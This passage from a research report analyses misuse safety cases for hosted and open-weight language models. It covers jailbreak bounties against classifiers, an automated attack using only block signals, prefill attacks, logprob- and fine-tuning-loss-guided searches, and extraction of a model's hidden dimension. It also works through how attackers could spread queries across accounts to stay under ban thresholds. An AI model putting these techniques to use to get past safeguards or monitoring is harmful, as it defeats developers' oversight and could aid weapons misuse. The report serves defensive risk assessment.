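The success curves are based on little data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using one of two AI models. Eight of the ten people with one model scored zero, as did nine of the ten with the other. One non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and a written plan is still far from a successful attempt. The trial compared only the two models, so it does not help much in estimating p_none. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release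 Risk Management* (2026) points out that results like these also depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get.

There may be even less evidence for the number of attempts and the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also calculates risk as attack frequency times success probability times harm, but it assigns no values to frequency or harm for biological attacks. Clymer and colleagues leave these inputs to surveys of experts. They call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and recommend caution whenever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. The ratio between two estimates is more trustworthy than either estimate, because the number of attempts (a) and the damage (D) cancel out. In the worked example, the 40-day safeguards cut the harm by 49% whether there are 10 attempts per year or 1,000, though someone still has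 to estimate how long attackers persist.

Pessimistic values chosen to allow for uncertainty compound when they are multiplied together. If a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success to be safe, the risk estimate comes out eight times higher. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations like this would be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They leave making evaluations reliable without heavy conservatism to future work.

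Choosing pessimistic values does not fix the approach for harms that happen fast, because it relies on attempts that take weeks and need many answers. During that time, the effort of evading safeguards discourages attackers and the developer can react. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, and that a developer probably could not respond in time to an attack that takes days. For such harms, one successful jailbreak may be all an attacker needs, so the useful measure is the time until anyone finds the first one.

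## What can an attacker do with queries alone?

Everyone who can use a hosted model has query access, so a safeguards case has to hold against attackers who have nothing more. Until recently, there was a good argument that such attackers would fail against a strong classifier without a lot of skilled human work. An automated attack announced in February 2026 weakened that argument, but the attack worked under conditions that few real attackers have.

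### Why a bare block seemed to protect a system

An attacker who sees only blocks can't tell a wording that nearly worked from a hopeless one, as logprobs would allow. Each reply carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If a share p of the attacker's queries gets through, the average information per reply, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each reply carries one bit of information on average only when the classifier lets half the queries through. If one query in 100 gets through, the average is 0.08 bits, and if one in 1,000 does, it is 0.011 bits. If the classifier blocks everything, the replies carry no information, however many queries the attacker sends.

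*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute's red team, explains that most earlier attack algorithms needed a classifier's confidence score, gradients or written feedback. An interface that reveals only whether a request was blocked stops those algorithms. It is less effective against people, who have their own ideas about what might work.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

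Anthropic has tested how well its Constitutional Classifiers withstand attacks by people. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), staff write rules about what is and isn't allowed, a language model turns the rules into example conversations, and Anthropic trains the input and output classifiers on them. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

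Anthropic first ran a bug bounty on a prototype, inviting 405 people and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary, reports 183 active participants over two months. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the bounty tested a stricter system than customers would have accepted.

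Anthropic traced one report of an apparently successful attack to a fault outside the classifiers. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

The better-known figure of 3,700 hours comes from Anthropic's week-long public demo in February 2025, in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The demo drew 339 people and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks fully universal and another borderline.

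With 339 people trying at once, the first universal jailbreak took less than a week, even at a rate of one in 3,700 hours. Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by acting on it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in a real deployment it could have investigated repeat offenders and patched. On the other hand, the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak is within the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, though many of the participants would presumably not have sold to a criminal at that price.

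### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from weaknesses they found through further attacks on the earlier system. That system's output classifier read answers without the questions, so a disguised answer could look harmless. Some attacks also disguised the request well enough to pass the input classifier. Such disguises tend to make the model less capable. Two of the attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between the two drops worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

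The main change is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. Used alone, it made the safeguards take about 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the team added a lightweight check that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier.

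Cunningham and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Their results for four versions were:

| System | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Attacks per million queries | Real traffic refused | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
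| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in compute are large. The evidence on robustness is encouraging but more limited, because the last row depends on a single attack. If the production version were no better than the last generation, we would expect 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, but the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12%, assuming attacks are independent.

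Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. This doesn't show that the production version is stronger than the system in the public demo. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be 63%.

Whether testing finds a jailbreak also depends on who is looking. No one found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version during its bounty programme, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who relied on the bounty alone would have reported no universal jailbreaks for a system that skilled people could break.

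### An automated attack that needs only the block signal

In February 2026, UK AISI announced a fully automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each input. It succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and against the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score on new harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with basic extra prompting |
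| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% |

The score measures whether an answer contains specific technical details. UK AISI calls the results universal jailbreaks because the attack worked on questions it had not been developed on. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak of its system would have met its bounty programme's standard.

Each reply still gave the attack at most one bit, but 660,000 replies can carry up to 660,000 bits, or about 82 kilobytes. Each query cost a twentieth of a cent. The attack program sent more than twice as many queries as all 339 people in Anthropic's demo combined.

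The low price doesn't include most of what the attack needed. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute used accounts that the developers had exempted from bans. The attack gets past only the classifier, so the team used a basic jailbreak found by a human to get past the main model's refusals. UK AISI has withheld some details and released no code or attack text, so a novice would have little information to work from.

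Some of these conditions are more reassuring than others. After paying once to develop the attack, a group could run it again for a few hundred dollars or sell it. Needing a jailbreak for the main model adds little difficulty, since UK AISI says these jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. The exemption from bans probably matters most, because an ordinary account that triggered the classifier hundreds of thousands of times would soon be banned.

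The attack may not have been tested against the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic was still trying out in a shadow deployment in December 2025. But a better classifier might not be enough. UK AISI describes the attack as a general algorithm, which a developer can't fix with one patch, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

### What bans and monitoring add

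As an invented example of how much bans could add to the cost, suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries and the developer bans an account after 50 flags. The 330,000 flags would use up 6,600 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times the query fees.

In general, the cost of accounts is

N × s × c ÷ B

where N is the number of queries, s the share that the classifier flags, c the price of an account and B the number of flags that leads to a ban. Varying the price and the threshold gives:

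| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | At $0.50 each | At $5 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66,000 | $33,000 | $330,000 | $3,300,000 |
| 50 | 6,600 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 |
| 500 | 660 | $330 | $3,300 | $33,000 |

Making accounts ten times as expensive has the same effect as banning them ten times as quickly. With a ban after 50 flags, a novice's $30,000 covers the whole search if accounts cost less than about $4.50 each. So a safety case that relies on bans needs evidence about what accounts cost, including stolen ones. The share of queries flagged can also vary. If an attacker could manage with only a tenth of the queries flagged, the $33,000 would fall to $6,600.

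Accounts also take time to get. If identity checks made each new account take five days, one person opening 6,600 one after another would need 90 years. An attacker would have to buy accounts in bulk or give up, and for a novice working alone, getting the accounts may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

Bans raise the cost of finding a jailbreak far more than the cost of using one. A finished jailbreak gets past the classifier, so the person using it sets off few flags and might need only one account. If a hundred people shared the $33,000, each would pay $330. Patching counters this by forcing attackers to find new jailbreaks. With a fix every 24 hours, the novice in the earlier example had to find 20. Twenty runs of this attack would cost $6,600 in fees without bans, and about $667,000 if the attacker lost a $5 account after every 50 flags. This assumes the developer notices each jailbreak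 within a day, which is harder if the attacker uses it sparingly.

A low threshold could also get legitimate customers banned. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the classifier flags one in two thousand ordinary queries. A person who sends 1,000 would probably never set it off, but a company that sends a million would set it off about 500 times. A developer would therefore do better to look at the share of queries flagged rather than the number, since that share is a thousand times higher for the invented attacker than for the average customer. Biologists and chemists would be most at risk of a wrongful ban, because their legitimate questions look most like the forbidden ones.

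An attacker with thousands of accounts can also keep each one below the threshold, which is the reason to monitor traffic as a whole. Suppose a developer handles 100 million queries a day and normally flags 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If the attacker's 330,000 flags all arrived on one day, the total would be more than seven times the usual number. Spread over a month, they would raise it by 22%, and over a year by less than 2%. Simple totals would miss the year-long attack, so the monitor would need to recognise similar queries across accounts. Simple totals still have some value, because they force the attacker to take a year, and few novices are likely to persist that long.

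OpenAI lists account-level signals, monitoring and enforcement among its safeguards for GPT-5.6. To count such measures in a safety case, a developer would have to test them against an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts.

### What it costs to break current models with known techniques

UK AISI's attack took specialists months of work. Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, asked what someone could do in July 2026 with techniques already in circulation. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program put together 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

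Each candidate went through up to three stages of testing. It first had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests in a domain, then on half of 24, and finally on at least three quarters of 72. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
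|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |

The two low prices are the total spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who wants just one jailbreak, and wants to be sure it is reliable, should expect to pay more. Timm and colleagues estimate $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These estimates leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model, so the $58 figure for Grok 4.5 would be the wrong one to use in a safety case about biological weapons. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, which is hard to reconcile with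 the technical report.

The dollar figures cover query fees only. The opening stage alone sent 60,000 requests to each model (1,500 candidates times 40 requests). If a developer flagged every request and banned accounts after 50 flags, a real attacker would need 1,200 accounts, which would cost $6,000 at $5 each.

### How to put a price on a jailbreak that nobody has found

A lower bound for the two strongest models is possible because a long run of failures limits how common successful attacks can be. If a share q of all candidate attacks would work, the chance that n randomly chosen candidates all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so if all n fail, we can be 95% confident that q is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

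For example, if 1,000 candidates fail and each costs $10 to test, then at most 0.3% of candidates work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would need at least 333 tries on average, costing about $3,330. But if exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries, for $1,000 or less. A bound on the average hides these quick successes, just as averaging red-teamers' times does.

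Timm and colleagues use this method to get a bound of $14,200 per domain, which may be too high. They consider one attacker who tests every candidate on 103 requests, and another who screens each candidate on 8 requests and continues only with the promising ones. Screening cuts the median cost for Grok 4.5 from $925 to $164, but the bound for the strongest models is $14,200 for both attackers. Almost every candidate would fail the screening against a model that refuses nearly everything, so by the paper's formula the second attacker's bound should be nearer 8/103 of $14,200, or about $1,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank above the other two models, but by much less than the hundredfold difference the paper reports.

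The bound also applies only to attackers who search in this way. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, including UK AISI's, because running such searches across so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

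The leaderboard's candidates produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that expert testers at UK AISI developed one in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the disguises that weakened Claude Opus 4. OpenAI blocked the attacks it was told about, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

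The leaderboard is much better at exposing weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones. A developer whose model withstands the leaderboard's attacks has ruled out one low-effort kind of attack, but still needs results from attacks by skilled people and adaptive programs.

These results also go out of date quickly. F5, which sells security products, reports in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) that in August Claude Fable 5 entered its security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has since placed the newer Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5 doesn't measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, so its scores can't replace FAR.AI's in an estimate of risk. But the move from last place to third suggests that a developer can greatly change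 a model's resistance to known attacks between versions, and that a safety case for a new version needs new tests.

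## What do log probabilities, prefilling and fine-tuning give an attacker?

Log probabilities can help an attacker by giving better feedback on failed attempts, which shortens the search for a jailbreak. Prefilling gives the attacker control over more than the request, which can make a search unnecessary. Fine-tuning can give both feedback and control.

### How logprobs guide a search

In the sun example, the logit for "Sorry" was 5 and the logit for "The" was 2. Suppose the attacker makes small random changes to the request, and one change in 50 raises the logit for "The" by 0.8 while the rest do nothing. Four useful changes would raise it to 5.2, and the model would answer.

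With logprobs, the attacker can spot each useful change and keep it. Finding one takes 50 queries on average, so finding four takes about 200. An attacker who sees only the most likely token gets "Sorry" until all four changes are in place, and so must find all four at once, which takes 50⁴, or 6.25 million, queries on average.

Real attackers who see only text usually do better than this, because they choose their changes more carefully than at random and can often count how many times each wording gets through. But counting works only if some attempts succeed. If a compliant opening has a probability of one in a million, an attacker who sees only text gets only refusals. With logprobs, the attacker would see a value of −13.8 and could spot any improvement immediately, provided the API listed that token.

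In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) ran this kind of search against the leading models of the time. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as a judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10.

| Model | Success with a fixed wording | Success after adding the search |
|---|---|---|
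| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | 12% |

R2D2's developers trained it to resist automated searches. A different fixed wording succeeded on 90% of requests to it, and adding the search raised that to 100%. On GPT-4o, the wording that worked on other models failed on every request, and the search barely helped until the researchers wrote new wording. A graded score therefore seems most useful for improving wording that already nearly works, which someone still has to write.

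OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and those values could vary between identical queries. Neither limitation stopped the search, though Andriushchenko and colleagues say this variation made it less effective. They also note that a perfect score from the judge doesn't always mean the answer would help an attacker.

The search used up to 10,000 queries per attempt. With the invented figures used earlier for bans, the lost accounts would cost $500, compared with $33,000 for UK AISI's attack. The comparison shows how logprobs could save an attacker money, but the ratio doesn't measure what they are worth because the two attacks had different targets.

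Logprobs give information about the model, not about the classifiers around it. An attacker who uses them to get past the model's refusals may still have the answer blocked by an output classifier. Andriushchenko and colleagues thought similar methods could work against such classifiers, but did not test this.

The models in the table are long out of date. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up much better in the test described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but that test left out adaptive attacks, such as a search guided by logprobs. Its results therefore don't show how much risk a developer would add by returning logprobs.

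### What logprobs reveal about the model

Logprobs can also expose facts about a model that its developer keeps secret. Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, h, which often gives a rough idea of the model's size. The last layer then computes the logits:

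ℓ = W g

Here g is the hidden state, ℓ is the vector of logits, and W is a weight matrix with h columns and one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. For any prompt, ℓ is a weighted sum of the columns of W, so all logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most h dimensions. Each vector has one entry per token, which can mean 100,000 entries or more, while h is usually a few thousand.

Suppose a tiny model has a hidden dimension of 2 and three tokens. Its rows of W are (1, 0) for "Sorry", (0, 1) for "The" and (1, −2) for "Helios". Three prompts give:

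| Prompt | Hidden state | Sorry | The | Helios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | −2 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. C equals five times A minus seven times B, so the three vectors span only two dimensions, whereas three unrelated vectors would normally span three. The attacker can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2. In every row, the logit for "Helios" also equals the logit for "Sorry" minus twice the logit for "The". That relationship comes from W, so the attacker also learns something about the weights.

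For a real model, an attacker collects vectors until new ones stop adding dimensions. Rounding errors keep the fit from being exact, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in how much each further dimension contributes. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested the method on six open models and got within one of the published hidden dimension for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

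Commercial APIs don't return full logit vectors, so the attack on OpenAI's models also relied on logit bias, a feature that lets customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker can use it to push other tokens into the short list of logprobs that the API returns, a few at a time. Each query includes the same reference token, because comparing the other tokens with it removes the unknown constant that separates logprobs from logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and five logprobs per reply, that leaves four new tokens per query, so one full vector takes about 25,000 queries.

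With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

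OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, and only up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of the hidden dimension of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Using nearly 6,000 outputs, they estimated it at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because corrupted outputs could only raise the estimate and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The second reason is fairly weak, since babbage-002's hidden dimension is 1,536, which is not a power of two. The evidence supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports 4,096.

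Hiding logprobs would not have stopped the attack. Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits using logit bias alone, though their best method for doing so took about 15 times as many queries per logit. Logprobs and logit bias might each look acceptable separately, but together they greatly reduced the number of queries the attack needed, so a developer has to assess features in combination.

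For a safety case about misuse, an attacker learning the last layer has little direct effect. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to others. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the last layer holds about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times a hidden dimension of 4,096), or 2% of the total, so an attacker who has only that layer is still far from having weight access.

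The subspace can also help outsiders hold developers to account. Because it differs from one model to another, Finlayson and colleagues propose using it to detect unannounced changes. In principle, a reviewer could use it to check that a developer is serving the model described in its safety case.

Researchers are still finding out what logits reveal. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the top logits that ordinary APIs expose can be used to predict, with better-than-chance accuracy, many attributes that the query didn't ask about. This mainly threatens confidentiality. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering logits slightly to stop attackers from working out the model's hidden dimension.

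### Why prefilling works

An attacker who can prefill doesn't have to search for a request that makes a compliant opening likely, because they can write that opening themselves. Normally, a model picks each token y_t from the distribution

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the request and the other terms are the tokens of the answer so far. If the attacker supplies the first k tokens, the model's own choices begin with

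P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

where the hats mark the attacker's tokens. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, explain that safety training often makes refusal very likely immediately after a harmful request. Once the answer has begun in a compliant way, a refusal is a much less likely continuation.

How much prefilling helps an attacker depends on whether the model can still refuse partway through its answer. Suppose a prefilled answer needs 20 more tokens. If the model has a 2% chance of breaking off to refuse at each token, it completes 67% of its answers (0.98²⁰). If the chance is 15%, it completes only 4%. A fairly modest tendency to refuse would therefore stop most attempts if it lasted through the whole answer, though an attacker who could retry freely would still succeed about once in 26 tries.

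Prefilling let attackers jailbreak models that revealed no logprobs. In 2024, Anthropic's API did not return logprobs, which attackers could have used to guide a search, but it did accept prefilled answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100% success with prefilling on every Claude model they tested, without any search. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant, needing up to 100 tries per request, and the judge sometimes counted its harmless answers as successes.

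### How well models resist prefilling

Struppek and colleagues carried out the largest study of prefilling so far. They tested 50 open-weight models on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They used 23 strategies for writing the opening of the model's answer, and generated five versions per strategy for each request. A strategy counted as successful on a request if at least one of its five versions led to an answer that two automated judges both rated as strongly helpful. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without prefilled text, as many times as with it, to separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts.

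DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 plain attempts, so prefilling could add little. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next were much better at refusing plain requests.

The best single prefilling strategy succeeded on more than 90% of requests to four of the six large recent models that the researchers examined most closely, on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7, and on about 32% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking. An attacker who tried all 23 strategies would have succeeded on 75% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking and on nearly every request to the other five. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

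The success of prefilling depended heavily on the strategy. Averaged over the six models, the best strategy succeeded 74% of the time, while a generic phrase of agreement succeeded only 20% of the time. For GPT-OSS 120B, the combined success rate was 25% when the researchers put the text at the start of the model's reasoning and at least 99% when they put it elsewhere. A developer who tested only the first placement would have concluded that the model resisted prefilling fairly well. Tailoring the openings to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate from 32% to 55%, and a further change raised it to 84%.

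Prefilling can also make a model less capable, which matters because the evasion tests described by Clymer and colleagues give only partial credit for weaker answers. GPT-OSS 120B normally solved 96% of a set of mathematics problems. Generic prefilling lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points, but a tailored opening lowered it by only about 5. Qwen3-Next's score fell little or not at all with most strategies. Struppek and colleagues add that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning, so even a weakened model could be useful to an attacker.

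They also compared prefilling with copies of three models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. The edited copies answered 78% to 98% of the requests, roughly what prefilling achieved with all the strategies available. By this measure, controlling the first few words of an answer can help an attacker about as much as controlling the weights. The answers differed in quality, though, with a judge model usually preferring the prefilled answers for GPT-OSS and the edited copies' answers for Qwen3-Next.

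The study's success rates could be too high for a hosted system. For several reasoning models, the harmful text appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which makes sense when the attacker runs the model themselves, but a hosted service could hide the reasoning. The requests were also fairly general, and nobody checked whether the answers were factually correct.

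Newer models are still vulnerable to prefilling. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a November test by FAR.AI in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. They used the same short text for every request, and it worked in all the threat domains they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

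That reuse makes the result more worrying than a similar rate in the February study, where each request had its own set of openings. Writing a new opening for each question takes an attacker a little work every time, whereas a reusable text makes even the sixtieth answer take almost no extra work. At 99.4%, the technique would easily meet the leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, though the reported figure is "up to" 99.4%, so the rate may be lower in some domains.

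Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware to run it can prefill its answers, whatever the company's own API allows. A safety case for the open release should count this attack in full. If a hosted model accepts prefilled answers, an output classifier could still block the harmful text, and the developer could ban the account. The 99.4% would then measure how often the attack gets past the model, and the developer would need to test separately how often the answer reaches the user. If a hosted system rejects prefilled answers, this exact attack doesn't work, although a request might still get the model to begin its answer in a similar way.

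### Fine-tuning as a source of control and feedback

Fine-tuning lets a customer change how a copy of the model behaves, including its tendency to refuse. According to *Trojan-Speak* (2026), fine-tuning access also weakened the protection classifiers provide, though unrestricted fine-tuning is not yet available for the most capable models.

A fine-tuning service can also help an attacker who doesn't want the fine-tuned model, because it reports a training loss. Each training example pairs an input with a desired output, and the loss measures how unlikely that output is under the model. In the simplest case, the loss is the negative sum of the desired tokens' logprobs. If the desired output for the sun question is the single token "The", with a probability of 4.7%, the loss is 3.07. Rewording the input so that the probability rises to 11.7% lowers the loss to 2.14. If the training barely changes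 the model, these losses approximate the original model's, so the attacker can use them to score each wording, much as they would use logprobs from the API.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemini models through the ordinary developer interface, which returned no logprobs. For long outputs, the reported loss tracked the average logprob almost perfectly. For short outputs, selecting candidates by loss didn't always find the best one, but it usually did better than selecting at random.

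The researchers built a prompt injection, an attack in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model will read on someone else's behalf. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who tries to get forbidden help. The researchers took 40 examples of hidden instructions from a public benchmark and searched for extra text that would make the model obey them. They then repeated the search with random numbers in place of the real losses.

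| Model | Original instructions | Search with random scores | Search with real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The search with random scores is the fairest comparison. Labunets and colleagues kept the best result from each search, so even a blind search had many chances to succeed. Nearly half of the total improvement came from these repeated attempts, and the losses added about 21 percentage points for each model. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported no such comparison for their attack on GPT-4 Turbo, so some of the rise in its success rate from 28% to 96% may also have come from trying many versions.

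All the attacks together cost less than $10, because Google charged nothing for fine-tuning at the time. Each example took 90 fine-tuning jobs, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers optimised the text separately for each example, so these were not universal attacks.

If every question needed a new jailbreak search at the slower pace of 60 hours, the 60 answers in the earlier worked example would take 3,600 hours, or 150 days. That would discourage most of the novices in the example. But an attacker could run searches in parallel on several accounts, and ten running at full speed would reduce the time to 15 days. A single universal jailbreak would reduce it much further. Labunets and colleagues tested only prompt injections, so the 60 hours doesn't measure how long evasion would take for misuse, but they argue that the same score could guide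 any attack that needs a loss value.

Monitoring might also miss this kind of search. Labunets and colleagues say that the provider can't distinguish their fine-tuning jobs from legitimate ones. The earlier arithmetic for bans assumed that a classifier flagged about half the attacker's queries, so it would understate the danger if the attacker could do most of the searching through jobs that nobody flags. The attacker doesn't need fine-tuning access to use the finished text, only a way to get it in front of the model.

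Google changed the settings available to customers in April 2025 to block this method. On other services, a developer that removes logprobs but still reports detailed training losses may leave attackers a slower way to get the same score.

Almost all these results measure a model's own behaviour, and only the *Trojan-Speak* result directly concerns classifiers. A developer can use the others to decide which features its red team needs, but not to estimate how often attacks would succeed against a system with several layers of safeguards.

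| Feature | What the attacker gains | Measured effect | Model alone or whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | A graded score for failed attempts | Success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 28% to 96% with a guided search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | The model's refusals |
| Logprobs with logit bias | The hidden dimension and the last layer | $1 and $4 respectively for ada (Carlini and colleagues) | The model's secrecy, with no measured effect on safeguards |
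| Prefilling | Control of the answer's opening | Compliance by Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine) | The model's refusals, which may be the only safeguard when someone runs the open weights |
| Training loss from fine-tuning | A noisy score for each attempt | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash was 65.3%, compared with 43.8% for random scores (Labunets and colleagues) | The model's resistance to prompt injection |
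| Fine-tuning itself | A copy that behaves differently | Weaker protection from classifiers (*Trojan-Speak*) | The model and classifiers together, but not account bans |

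## Which forms of access have developers restricted, and what did that achieve?

Developers have since restricted all of these features on at least some models, and they offer a few of their most capable models only to vetted customers. They have often given no reason and have published very little about the effect of the restrictions. The best measurements come from outside researchers and concern the theft of model details, which matters less for misuse than jailbreaks do.

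### Logprobs and logit bias

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 after Carlini and colleagues privately told them about the attack that recovers a model's last layer. The researchers don't specify the changes, but say they resemble the defences suggested in their paper. One suggested defence was to forbid queries that use logit bias and logprobs together, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that repeated the prompt.

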